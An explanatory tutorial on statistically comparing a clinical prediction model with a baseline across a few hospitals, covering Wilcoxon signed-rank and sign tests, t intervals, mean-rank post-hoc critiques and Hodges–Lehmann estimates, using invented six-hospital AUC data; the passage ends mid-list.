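# Comparing a model with a baseline across a few sites: Wilcoxon tests, effect sizes and confidence intervals

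## What a comparison across sites produces

A clinical prediction model uses data a hospital records about a patient, such as blood counts or a scan, to estimate the risk of a disease or outcome. Researchers who build a new model usually compare it with an older or simpler one, the baseline. They often do this at several sites, such as hospitals, clinics or donation centres, each with its own patients. At each site, they score both models on the same patients and subtract the baseline's score from the new model's, which gives one paired difference per site. A study at six hospitals therefore produces six differences, even if it includes thousands of patients. A statistical test that treats each site as one observation has a sample size of k, the number of sites.

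A comparison across five or ten sites gives only five or ten differences, and statisticians analyze them in different ways. Some use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and tests whether the gains outweigh the losses. Others average the differences and put a confidence interval around the average, or model how the advantage varies from site to site. These methods can give different results on the same data because they make different assumptions and answer different questions.

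### Where such comparisons occur

One setting is external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on patients whose data were not used to build it, usually from another place or a later period. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016, *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*). The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two groups.

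In *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, Shamai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) validated a model that uses microscope images and clinical details to estimate whether a genomic test would put a breast cancer patient at high risk. At four hospitals, the model's AUC ranged from 0.858 to 0.903, and the AUC of a version that used only the images ranged from 0.837 to 0.884.

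Federated learning produces the same kind of data. Several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records, and the natural baseline is the model each could have trained alone. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, using trial data from 25 donation centres to detect iron deficiency from routine blood counts. Federated training raised the mean AUC from 0.845 to 0.872, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.036). The Wilcoxon p-value was below 0.001, Cohen's d was 1.28, and AUC rose at 24 of the 25 centres.

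In a leave-one-site-out test, researchers train a model on every site except one, test it on the site left out, and repeat this for each site. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) applies this test to brain scans from 17 sites with 11 to 172 people each. The new model was more accurate than an earlier one, DeepGCN, at 12 of the 17 sites.

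### Six invented hospitals

The following data are invented. Six hospitals, A to F, score a baseline and a new model by AUC.

| Hospital | Baseline | New model | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.842 | 0.863 | +0.021 |
| B | 0.701 | 0.736 | +0.035 |
| C | 0.905 | 0.911 | +0.006 |
| D | 0.774 | 0.788 | +0.014 |
| E | 0.861 | 0.857 | −0.004 |
| F | 0.688 | 0.740 | +0.052 |
| Mean | 0.795 | 0.816 | +0.021 |
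| Standard deviation | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.020 |

Many papers would report only the means, with 0.816 in bold. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference and found that more than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. The median gain was 0.01, or five images in the median classification test set of 500.

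The means also leave out the pairing, which is the most useful feature of the table. Scores vary far more between hospitals than between the two models. Baseline scores span more than 0.2, from 0.688 at F to 0.905 at C, while the differences between the models span less than 0.06. Without the hospital labels, the table would be two unconnected lists of six scores. The gap between the averages would still be 0.021, but its standard error (roughly, how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth) would be 0.047, more than twice the gap. With the labels, the standard error is 0.008.

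The reason is a standard identity for the variance of a difference, here with the table's own values:

Var(new − baseline) = Var(new) + Var(baseline) − 2 Cov(new, baseline)

0.000411 = 0.005175 + 0.007878 − 2 × 0.006321

The covariance term is large because hospitals that are hard for one model are also hard for the other; the correlation between the two columns is 0.99. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of conditions both models face, such as a difficult mix of patients or an old scanner. If different hospitals had been hard for each model, pairing would have helped little. The same effect appears in real data in the breast cancer validation, where the two AUC ranges overlap heavily but the full model beat the image-only version at every hospital.

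Results can also be paired by patient. Christodoulou and colleagues call the agreement between two models' results their congruence, and show that a small gain's credibility depends on both congruence and the size of the test set.

### Why the differences vary

The differences in the table run from −0.004 to +0.052, and two separate things can push them apart.

Each hospital's scores come from a limited number of patients, and another year's patients would have given slightly different scores even if nothing about the hospital or the models had changed. At small sites this sampling error can be larger than all other sources of variation. The smallest site in the autism study had 11 people, so classifying one person differently changes a model's accuracy there by nine percentage points. The new model led DeepGCN at that site by 1.3 points, and this is one of the paper's 12 wins.

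The other cause is heterogeneity, real variation in the new model's advantage from site to site, which would remain even with unlimited patients. Sites differ enough to produce it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. The paper adds that equipment, definitions and clinical habits also differ, and that all of these change over time. A hospital whose patients resemble one another also tends to have a lower AUC, because similar patients get similar risks and are harder to tell apart.

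*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a model trained and tested on a mixture of three centres reaches 93.0% accuracy. When each centre in turn is held out of training, the accuracies on the held-out centres are 89%, 80% and 61%. Each centre has 200 examinations, so sampling error accounts for about three points either way, too little to explain the 28-point gap between the best and worst centres.

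A model's advantage over a baseline can vary across sites too. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new risk index for sepsis patients with a standard severity score combined with age at three American health systems. A day after admission to intensive care, the index's AUC was higher by about 0.13 in Massachusetts, where it was built, about 0.06 in Georgia and about 0.04 in Pennsylvania. Each site had thousands of patients, and the 95% intervals around the individual AUCs were only 0.02 to 0.04 wide, so most of the variation in the advantage is probably real rather than sampling error.

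The differences in the invented table reflect both causes, which can't be separated using the twelve scores alone. Hospital E's −0.004 may mean that the new model is truly worse there, or that an unlucky draw of patients hid a small gain. To tell which, an analyst needs the standard error of each hospital's difference, which requires patient-level data or at least the patient counts. Adding patients at each hospital reduces the sampling error but not the heterogeneity, and only adding hospitals helps with both. This is why it matters whether an analysis counts sites, patients or repeated training runs as its observations.

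### The terms in a results line

A results line like the one from the 25 donation centres contains several technical terms. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of such terms were widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. The definitions below follow *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) and use the six hospitals as the example.

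The null hypothesis is the assumption that a test can reject, here that the new model has no advantage. For the signed-rank test, it is more precisely that the differences between the model and the baseline follow a distribution symmetric about zero, so a gain of 0.02 is as likely as a loss of 0.02.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For the six hospitals, the two-sided signed-rank test, which counts both large gains and large losses as extreme, gives 0.0625. A one-sided test that counts only large gains gives half that, 0.031. Both values also depend on every other assumption of the calculation, including that nobody chose the analysis for its result.

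The significance level is the p-value at or below which a researcher rejects the null hypothesis, usually 0.05 by convention. It is part of the study's design and should be set before the data arrive. For the six hospitals, the two-sided p-value is above 0.05 and the one-sided p-value is below it, so a researcher who chose the side after seeing the data could also choose whether to reject the null hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues do defend one-sided tests where the practical question has only one side, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one.

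Power is the probability, before the study, that the test will reject the null hypothesis if an advantage of a stated size is real. Suppose the differences followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, close to the pattern in the table. Only about 35% of six-hospital studies would then reach a two-sided signed-rank p-value of 0.05 or less, so most would miss the real advantage.

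An effect size measures how large the advantage is. The mean difference of 0.021 and the median difference of 0.0175 are both effect sizes in units of AUC. Standardised effect sizes such as Cohen's d divide the mean difference by a standard deviation, so they have no units and depend on which standard deviation the analyst chose.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a matching test would not reject at 0.05. For the model's mean advantage across the six hospitals, the usual formula, which assumes roughly normal differences, gives −0.001 to 0.042. This interval barely includes zero, and it also includes an advantage twice the one observed.

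Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which an interval method produces an interval that contains the true value. A 95% method should have 95% coverage if its assumptions hold, and can fall short if they do not. Coverage describes the method rather than any single interval, so the interval from −0.001 to 0.042 either contains the true advantage or does not.

### Three questions a reader may have

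Readers want to learn different things from the same six differences. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026), a paper on detecting Parkinson's disease from gait, warns that performance pooled over sites, performance within a site and performance on transfer to another site "answer different questions", though authors often treat them as interchangeable. Three questions need to be kept separate when comparing two models.

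In the table, the new model did better than the baseline at five of the six sites. The only uncertainty about how the two compare at these sites comes from the finite number of patients at each hospital, and more patients would reduce it. A consortium that will use the model only at its own hospitals may need nothing further.

If the question is whether the model does better than the baseline, on average, at sites like these, the six hospitals stand in for a larger population of hospitals, so heterogeneity between them adds to the uncertainty. Greenland and colleagues point out that even the methods statisticians call non-parametric assume random sampling or randomisation. Hospitals are seldom chosen at random. They join a study because they have the data, the staff and the interest, so "sites like these" may mean well-equipped hospitals with a research department.

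A precise average across sites can still be a poor guide to how a model will do at a new one. When Riley and colleagues examined QRISK2, a British score for cardiovascular risk, at 364 general practices, the average AUC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval, the range they expected for a new practice, was 0.76 to 0.88. With few sites, this interval can be too wide to be useful. Zhu and colleagues estimated that their sepsis index had an average gain of 0.119 over the severity score with age, on a version of the AUC that compares only patients with equal severity scores. With only three sites, the prediction interval for a new hospital ran from −0.768 to 1.005, which excludes almost no possible value.

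If the table's mean and standard deviation for the invented hospitals were exactly right and the differences were normally distributed, the new model would score below the baseline at about 15% of new hospitals. Six hospitals are too few to estimate the mean or standard deviation precisely, so the true share could be much higher or close to zero.

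## The case for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Six differences give little information about the shape of a distribution. Supporters of rank tests therefore prefer a test that uses the order of the differences and makes few assumptions, and they usually recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two models scored at the same sites.

Frank Wilcoxon, an American chemist, introduced the test in 1945 in a four-page paper, *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (reprinted 1992), together with a companion test for unpaired samples. He wanted a quick method, and protection against non-normal data became a selling point only later. In one example, he ranked the shares of flies killed by two sprays to get "a rapid approximate idea" of significance, according to Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*. Noether (1992), in *Introduction to Wilcoxon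 (1945)*, calls it an "unpretentious little paper" whose two methods soon became central to non-parametric statistics, which doesn't assume a fixed family of distributions such as the normal.

In machine learning, the case for the test comes mainly from Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Demšar compared learning algorithms across data sets, which has the same structure as comparing models across hospitals.

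Demšar began by surveying 174 papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning, from 1999 to 2003, that compared at least two methods. Depending on the year, between 26% and 53% of them made some overall comparison, but they had no standard way of doing it. Some researchers averaged scores over the data sets. Others ran t-tests on every pair of methods, mostly without correcting for the number of tests. Others counted wins, or only the wins that were significant on their own data set.

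### Demšar's objections to the paired t-test

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error and compares the result with Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of sites. For the six invented hospitals, t is 0.0207 / 0.0083 = 2.50, and the two-sided p-value is 0.055. Demšar thought the test was conceptually inappropriate for most comparisons over data sets, and statistically unsafe.

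Demšar's conceptual objection to the t-test is that scores from different data sets may not be commensurable, so a gain of 0.02 may be worth more on one than on another. At hospital C, where the baseline already reaches 0.905, a gain of 0.02 would close about a fifth of the distance to a perfect AUC. At hospital F, with a baseline of 0.688, it would close about a sixteenth. A t-test averages the differences, so it treats the two gains as equal. Dividing each difference by the average score of the two models is a partial remedy, which Demšar tried in his experiments. His objection to averaging does not extend to data sets on closely related problems, such as databases on one disease from different institutions.

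The paired t-test assumes that the differences between the model and the baseline are normally distributed, which matters unless there are about 30 data sets or more. Normality tests have little power in small samples, so they are unlikely to detect a violation. A researcher with eight sites therefore has to rely on the assumption but can't reliably check it.

Demšar also objected that outliers distort the t-test. If the new model's gain at hospital F were 0.152 instead of 0.052, the mean gain would rise from 0.021 to 0.037. But the standard deviation would nearly triple, so t would fall to 1.58 and the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.055 to 0.17. The signed-rank p-value would stay the same, because F's gain is already the largest and its rank would not change.

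### The procedure

The signed-rank test takes the same paired differences as the t-test and works through them in five steps.

1. Subtract the baseline's score from the new model's score at each site.
2. Rank the differences by absolute size, ignoring the signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
3. Give tied differences the average of the ranks they would share. If two differences tie for third and fourth place, both get 3.5.
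4. Add up the ranks of the gains, R+, and the ranks of the losses, R−. Together they always make k(k + 1)/2.
5. Take the smaller sum, T, and reject the null hypothesis if T is at or below the critical value for k sites.

Demšar ranks differences of exactly zero with the rest and splits their ranks evenly between R+ and R−, dropping one zero if there is an odd number of them. Wilcoxon dropped all zeros before ranking, and most software still does so by default. Scores should keep all their decimals, because rounding creates ties and zeros, which reduce power.

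Statistical tables list exact critical values up to about k = 25. For more sites, T is roughly normal, and the statistic is

z = (T − k(k + 1)/4) / √(k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/24)

with rejection at the 0.05 level if z is below −1.96.

Demšar's worked example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. One version sets the minimum number of training examples in a leaf (an end point of the tree) to zero. The other chooses that minimum by cross-validation within the training data. Demšar scored both by AUC on 14 public data sets.

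| Data set | Tuned minus untuned | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Adult (sample) | +0.005 | 3.5 |
| Iris | −0.005 | 3.5 |
| Ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 |
| Liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 |
| Breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 |
| Voting | +0.009 | 8 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | +0.017 | 9 |
| Wine | +0.021 | 10 |
| Primary tumour | +0.022 | 11 |
| Contraceptive choice | +0.033 | 12 |
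| Rheumatism | +0.047 | 13 |
| Lymphography | +0.063 | 14 |

Each side gets the rank of one zero difference, so the ranks add up to 3.5 + 7 + 1.5 = 12 for the losses and 93 for the gains. The critical value for 14 data sets at the 0.05 level is 21. Since 12 is below it, Demšar rejects the hypothesis that the two versions perform equally well. Dropping the zeros leads to the same conclusion, with 12 data sets, rank sums of 71.5 and 6.5, and a critical value of 13.

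For the six hospitals, the ranks run E, C, D, A, B, F, from the smallest difference to the largest. The only loss is at E, which has rank 1, so R− = 1 and R+ = 20. If the null hypothesis holds, each rank is as likely to belong to a gain as to a loss, so the 64 possible combinations of gains and losses are equally likely. Two of them give R− of 1 or less, one with no losses and one with a single loss at the smallest difference. Two more give R+ of 1 or less. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 4/64 = 0.0625, just above 0.05. With six sites, the p-value can be lower only if all the differences are in the same direction.

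### What the test assumes

The coin-toss argument depends on the null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric about zero. This holds if the two models are interchangeable, because swapping the labels "new" and "baseline" then reverses the sign of every difference without making any result more or less likely.

Researchers often state the hypothesis in terms of the median instead. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) evaluates language models that classify rows of tables without training examples. The researchers subtract 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, from each model's AUC on 24 data sets. They follow Demšar in treating each data set as one observation, and average up to five runs on each before testing. Their stated null hypothesis is that the median difference is zero or less.

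The two wordings agree only if the distribution is symmetric. Suppose a model loses by no more than 0.01 at half of all sites and gains more than 0.01 at the other half. Zero is then a median of its differences. But in a sample of 24 sites that split evenly, the 12 gains would have the 12 highest ranks. The rank sums would be 222 and 78, and the signed-rank test would reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.04.

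This is because the signed-rank test measures something between a median and a mean. R+ equals the number of pairs of sites, including each site paired with itself, whose average difference is positive. The six hospitals form 21 such pairs, and 20 of them have a positive average. E and C average +0.001, and only E paired with itself is negative. With many sites, the test will tend to reject whenever the average of two randomly chosen differences is more likely to fall on one side of zero than on the other. If the differences are distributed symmetrically, that can happen only when their centre, which is both the mean and the median, is not zero.

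In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Urbano (2026) argues against the signed-rank test mainly because it assumes symmetry. The paper concerns information retrieval, where researchers compare two search systems over a set of search topics. Urbano reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that 18 describe non-parametric methods as making no assumptions. About half of the books don't mention that the signed-rank test requires symmetry.

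Urbano then simulated 100,000 samples at each of several sizes, from skewed distributions with a true mean of zero, and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. At a skewness of 1, which about a quarter of real comparisons between search systems exceed, the signed-rank test rejected in 9.2% of samples of 50 topics and 45% of samples of 500. The t-test's rejection rate stayed between 5.1% and 5.4%. The signed-rank test did worse with more data because a larger sample makes it more likely to detect the skew.

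These rejections are errors only if the signed-rank test is read as a test of the mean. Skewed differences aren't symmetric about zero, so the test's own null hypothesis is false in these simulations and rejecting it is correct. Earlier simulations by other researchers had found the test acceptable, and Urbano suggests this was because they drew both systems' scores from the same model, which made the system labels interchangeable.

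The objection also matters less when there are only a few sites. In Urbano's samples of five, the signed-rank test never rejected under skew, because so few rank sums are possible, while the t-test rejected 7% of the time at a skewness of 1 and 19% at a skewness of 5. The false alarms Urbano warns of mainly affect comparisons with 50 or more observations.

### The sign test

A researcher who doubts that the score differences are symmetrically distributed can use the sign test, which uses only the number of wins. If the two models are equivalent, each should win at about half the sites, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. The sign test requires independent sites, but the scores don't have to be comparable across them.

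The sign test has less power as a result. At the six hospitals, the new model wins five times, and the sign test's two-sided p-value is 14/64 = 0.22, against 0.0625 for the signed-rank test. The sign test ignores that the one loss was also the smallest difference. The autism model from the brain-scan study, which beat DeepGCN at 12 of 17 sites, would get a sign-test p-value of 0.14. In the C4.5 example, Demšar counts 11 wins out of 14, including one of the two ties, and calls the result significant from a table of critical values. An exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.057, so even that result is marginal.

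Some researchers in Demšar's survey counted only wins that were statistically significant within a single data set, reasoning that the others might be luck. Demšar objects with an example in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Any single win could be chance, but it is absurd to suppose that A was lucky 1,000 times in a row. Counting only significant wins would discard all of this evidence and make the count less reliable.

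### Demšar's experiment

Demšar also compared the tests on real results. He took seven learning algorithms and 40 real data sets, drew ten of the data sets at random, ran the tests on the ten differences between a pair of algorithms, and repeated this 1,000 times. He could also tilt the draw towards data sets that favoured one of the two algorithms, to imitate a researcher who picks problems that suit a new method. (In a real study, he notes, choosing data sets this way would be cheating.)

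The signed-rank test gave much lower p-values than the t-test and rejected the null hypothesis more often in almost all cases. A t-test on relative differences did slightly worse than one on raw differences, and the sign test was the weakest of the four. In theory, the t-test should have more power when its assumptions hold, so Demšar took its weaker results as evidence that real comparisons across data sets violate those assumptions. He recommended the signed-rank test unless there are many data sets or good reason to expect normally distributed differences.

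This inference is reasonable but indirect. A test can reject more often because it detects more real differences or because it raises more false alarms, and with real algorithms nobody knows which differences are real. The 1,000 draws also overlap, with two untilted draws of ten from the same 40 data sets sharing two or three on average. The draws show how the tests behave on this collection, and the tests might rank differently on a collection with more skewed differences.

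Demšar knew that he was not measuring the tests' error rates, and he declined to call any of the tests correct because each assumes something different about what can be compared across data sets. The t-test treats a gain of 0.04 as worth exactly twice a gain of 0.02, the signed-rank test treats it only as worth more, and the sign test counts each gain as one win. The tests detect different kinds of difference, so whether the null hypothesis should be rejected depends partly on which test the researcher has chosen. Demšar also thought that artificial data with a known answer would not have settled the matter, because to build it he would have had to decide how close to normal or how commensurable real scores are, which was the question in dispute.

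He also found that the test results were unstable. Two draws of ten data sets could easily lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of algorithms, especially when the difference was close to the significance threshold. He advised using as many suitable data sets as possible.

### More than two models

When a study compares several models, Demšar recommends starting with the Friedman test. At each site, the researcher ranks the models from best (1) to worst, then averages each model's ranks over the sites. If all m models are equivalent, the average ranks R₁ to Rₘ should all lie near (m + 1)/2. The Friedman statistic measures how far they stray:

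χ² = 12k / (m(m + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − m(m + 1)²/4]

Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 data sets. Their average ranks are 3.14 for the untuned program, 2.89 and 2.00 for the versions with one tuned setting, and 1.96 for the version with both tuned. The Friedman statistic is 9.28, large enough to reject the hypothesis that all four are equivalent.

Finding out which models differ requires a post-hoc test. Under the usual one, the Nemenyi test, two models differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference, here 1.25. The widest gap is 1.18, so no pair differs significantly, even though the Friedman test indicated that the four models are not all alike. If the researcher planned only to compare each tuned version with the untuned one, there are fewer comparisons to correct for, so the critical difference falls to 1.16 and the fully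 tuned version differs significantly from the untuned one.

García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, argue that the Nemenyi test is too conservative for comparing all pairs. In a comparison of five classifiers on 30 data sets, it found differences in four of the ten pairs. Holm's procedure, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each one after that, found five. Two other procedures, which use the fact that if A differs from B, then C cannot equal both, found six and eight.

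Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the result of a mean-ranks test between models A and B depends on which other models are in the study, because those models affect the average ranks of A and B. In one of their constructed examples, A scores 50 and B scores 80 on ten data sets, and the scores are reversed on ten others. A direct test of A against B, whether t-test, signed-rank or sign test, gives a p-value of 1. Three more models are then added. On the first ten data sets, all three score between A and B, which puts A and B four ranks apart. On the other ten, two of them beat both A and B and one loses to both, so A and B stay next to each other in rank. The average ranks become 2 for A and 3.5 for B (here a higher rank is better), and the mean-ranks test finds a significant difference between them.

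In the mean-ranks test, the other models in the comparison can also hide a real difference between two models. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two models that truly differed, using 20 data sets. The sign test detected the difference 94% of the time, while the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time when the pool included three much better models.

Real classifiers behave the same way. Benavoli and colleagues ran seven of them on 54 data sets and compared naive Bayes with a refinement of it in every group of four that included both. The difference between the two was significant in seven of the ten groups, although neither classifier's scores changed from group to group. A signed-rank test on the pair gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are in the group. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend a signed-rank test for each pair, or a sign test where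 the differences may not be symmetrically distributed, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

A researcher can widen a new model's lead over the baseline in average rank by adding several weaker variants of the model to the study, without improving the model itself. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) makes the same criticism of critical difference diagrams, the charts of average ranks that Demšar introduced and that many machine learning papers include.

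### Ranks and the size of a gain

Converting differences to ranks discards information about their size. Hospital F's gain has rank 6 whether it is 0.052 or 0.152, which protects the test from outliers but also hides how much better the model did there. For this reason, researchers often report an effect size next to the test. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), for example, uses signed-rank tests with Holm's correction and also reports an effect size.

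In *MARS*, Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026) propose weighting ranks by the size of the differences between models. They object to "magnitude-blindness", in which a win by 0.01% counts as much as a win by 50%. Their method, Magnitude-Aware Rank Statistics, multiplies each model's rank on a data set by a weight. The weight is the distance from the worst score to the best, divided by the distance from the worst score to the model's own. The best model has a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a model's score approaches the worst. The worst model would have an infinite weight, so it gets the largest of the other weights plus a penalty. A model's final score is the average of its weighted ranks, and lower is better.

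In one of six constructed scenarios, method A beats method B by 0.95 to 0.50 on 20 data sets and loses by 0.94 to 0.95 on 20 others, while method C scores 0.30 throughout. A and B tie with an ordinary average rank of 1.5. The weighted scores, about 1.5 for A and 3.75 for B, rank A ahead, as most people would want.

The complaint applies more to average ranks than to the signed-rank test. In this scenario, every gain for A is larger than every loss, so the signed ranks add up to 610 for A and 210 for B, and a signed-rank test would favour A with a p-value below 0.01. The signed-rank test can still mislead, though. If B wins on 30 data sets by 0.0001 and A wins on the other ten by 0.75, the mean difference is 0.19 in A's favour, but the rank sums favour B, 465 to 355.

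Rajabinasab and colleagues designed the scenarios for MARS to show where ordinary ranks fail, and they do not measure how often MARS produces false positives. They advise researchers to keep using the signed-rank test with Holm's correction to decide significance. The weights in MARS also depend on the best and worst models in the pool, so Benavoli and colleagues' objection still applies.

With only one model and one baseline, the method stops working because the winner at each site always scores 1 and the loser always scores 4, whatever the margin. Without method C in the first scenario, A and B would tie at 2.5. At the six hospitals, the new model would score 1.5 and the baseline 3.5, and neither score would change if every gain were ten times larger.

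## The case for the mean difference with a confidence interval

A signed-rank test on the six hospitals gives rank sums of 20 and 1 and a p-value of 0.0625. A hospital deciding whether to replace its baseline model can see from these numbers that the gains outweigh the losses, but not by how much. Statisticians who favour estimation over testing start by reporting the mean paired difference in the metric's own units, with a confidence interval to show how precise that estimate is.

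The mean gain at the six hospitals is 0.021 in AUC. For every hundred pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, the new model ranks about two more in the right order than the baseline does. The 95% t interval, derived below, runs from −0.001 to 0.042, or from roughly no gain to about four extra pairs per hundred. A hospital that would switch only for at least one extra pair per hundred can see that the data neither establish nor rule out a gain that large.

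The p-value can't show whether a gain is large enough to matter, because it has no units. If every difference in the table were ten times smaller, the paired t-test would still give a p-value of 0.055, although few hospitals would change their software for a gain of 0.002. The interval also gives the result of the test, because the 95% t interval excludes zero exactly when the two-sided t-test gives a p-value below 0.05.

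### When averaging across sites makes sense

Demšar objected to averaging over unrelated data sets, which in his example ranged from mushrooms to voting records. But he made an exception for studies that compare algorithms on related problems, such as "medical databases for a certain disease from different institutions". Six hospitals that score the same two models for the same disease, with the same metric, fit that description almost exactly. At each hospital, a gain of 0.02 means two more correctly ranked pairs per hundred.

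The hospitals do have to define the disease the same way and score similar kinds of patients. If one hospital counts every infection and another counts only infections that lead to intensive care, the two AUCs measure performance on different tasks, and Demšar's objection applies again.

Outliers are still a problem when scores are comparable. If hospital F's gain were 0.152 instead of 0.052, the t interval would widen to −0.023 to 0.098. The data would then seem to be much weaker evidence about the model, even though the other five hospitals' results hadn't changed. Demšar also disliked the way an average lets an excellent result at one site make up for poor results elsewhere, though he allowed that some researchers may want this. A health system that cares about its total number of correct diagnoses might accept a small loss at hospital E in return for a large gain at F, but the patients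 at E might not.

A metric with a ceiling causes a different problem. Hospital C's baseline AUC is 0.905, so no model can gain more than 0.095 there, while a model at F could gain up to 0.312. The gains in the table mostly shrink as the baseline rises, from 0.052 at F to 0.006 at C, so the mean gain depends on how many hospitals with high baselines are in the study.

One remedy is to convert each AUC to log-odds, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which has no ceiling, and take the differences on that scale. The mean gain at the six hospitals is 0.119, with a t interval from 0.014 to 0.225. This means the odds of ranking a pair correctly rise by about 13%, with an interval from 1% to 25%. The t-test's p-value falls from 0.055 to 0.033, while the signed-rank p-value stays at 0.0625 because E's loss is the smallest difference on either scale. Both scales are defensible, but a researcher who tries both and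 reports the one with the smaller p-value makes that p-value meaningless, so the scale has to be chosen before seeing the data.

Hospitals also differ in size. The plain mean gives each hospital the same weight, so it describes the average hospital. If E had scored 3,000 patients and each of the others 300, weighting each hospital by its number of patients would reduce the mean gain from 0.021 to 0.006, and this weighted mean would describe the average patient. The plain mean also gives a noisy result from a tiny site as much weight as a precise one from a large site. Choosing better weights requires a model of heterogeneity to estimate how much the true gain varies between hospitals.

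### The t interval

The t interval takes the mean of the paired differences and extends the same distance on each side:

mean ± t × SD / √k

SD is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For six hospitals, t is 2.571. The mean difference is 0.0207 and the standard error, SD / √k, is 0.0203 / √6 = 0.0083. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.0207 ± 0.0213, or −0.001 to 0.042.

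The multiplier is 1.96 for large samples. It is larger for small samples because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few differences, and a small sample often underestimates it. The multiplier is 12.71 for two sites, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five, 2.26 for ten and 2.06 for 25.

A researcher who uses 1.96 anyway gets what is often called the normal interval. For the six hospitals it runs from 0.004 to 0.037, which excludes zero. This interval would be correct if the researcher knew the true standard deviation, but six sites give only an estimate of it.

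The t interval has exactly 95% coverage if the sites are independent and their differences follow a normal distribution. If the differences aren't normal, the effect on coverage depends on how their distribution departs from normal. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2025) reviews nearly a century of work on this question. If the distribution is symmetric but has heavier tails than the normal, meaning extreme values are more common, 95% t intervals tend to cover the true mean more than 95% of the time. This is because an extreme value increases the standard error proportionally more than it increases the mean. If hospital F's gain grew without limit, t would fall towards 1 and the interval would include zero. Outliers in both directions therefore widen the t interval but seldom make it miss the true mean.

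Skewed differences are a more serious problem. In Urbano's samples of five, the t-test's error rates imply that the matching intervals contained the true mean about 93% of the time at a skewness of 1 and 81% at a skewness of 5. The direction of the skew also matters. Suppose a model gains about 0.01 at nine sites in ten and loses 0.09 at the tenth, which has an unusual type of scanner. Its mean gain is zero, but 53% of six-site studies would include no site with that scanner. Those studies would find six small gains and a narrow interval above zero, and no calculation on the six gains could detect the missing type of site.

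With the opposite skew, where most sites show small gains and a few show large ones, the interval tends to lie too low and understate the gain. If the population has a long upper tail, the sample may contain too few values from it, so a good interval has to reach further up. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, points out that this is counterintuitive, because many people who see a few very large values expect a good interval to discount them and reach further down.

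Hesterberg also rejects the common rule, which Demšar used, that 30 observations are enough for a t interval. For data from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, Hesterberg found that about 5,000 observations are needed before the interval misses the true mean on each side at close to the intended rate of 2.5%. This standard is strict, since total coverage gets close to its intended level with far fewer observations because errors on the two sides partly cancel. But a claim that a new model is better depends on only one side of the interval, so Hesterberg's standard is the relevant one.

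### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate and its interval

A researcher who prefers rank tests can still report the size of a gain. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which two statisticians, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, derived from the signed-rank test, is the median of the pairwise averages that the test counts. For the six hospitals, the 21 averages, sorted and multiplied by 1,000, are:

−4, 1, 5, 6, 8.5, 10, 13.5, 14, 15.5, 17.5, **20.5**, 21, 24, 24.5, 28, 29, 33, 35, 36.5, 43.5, 52

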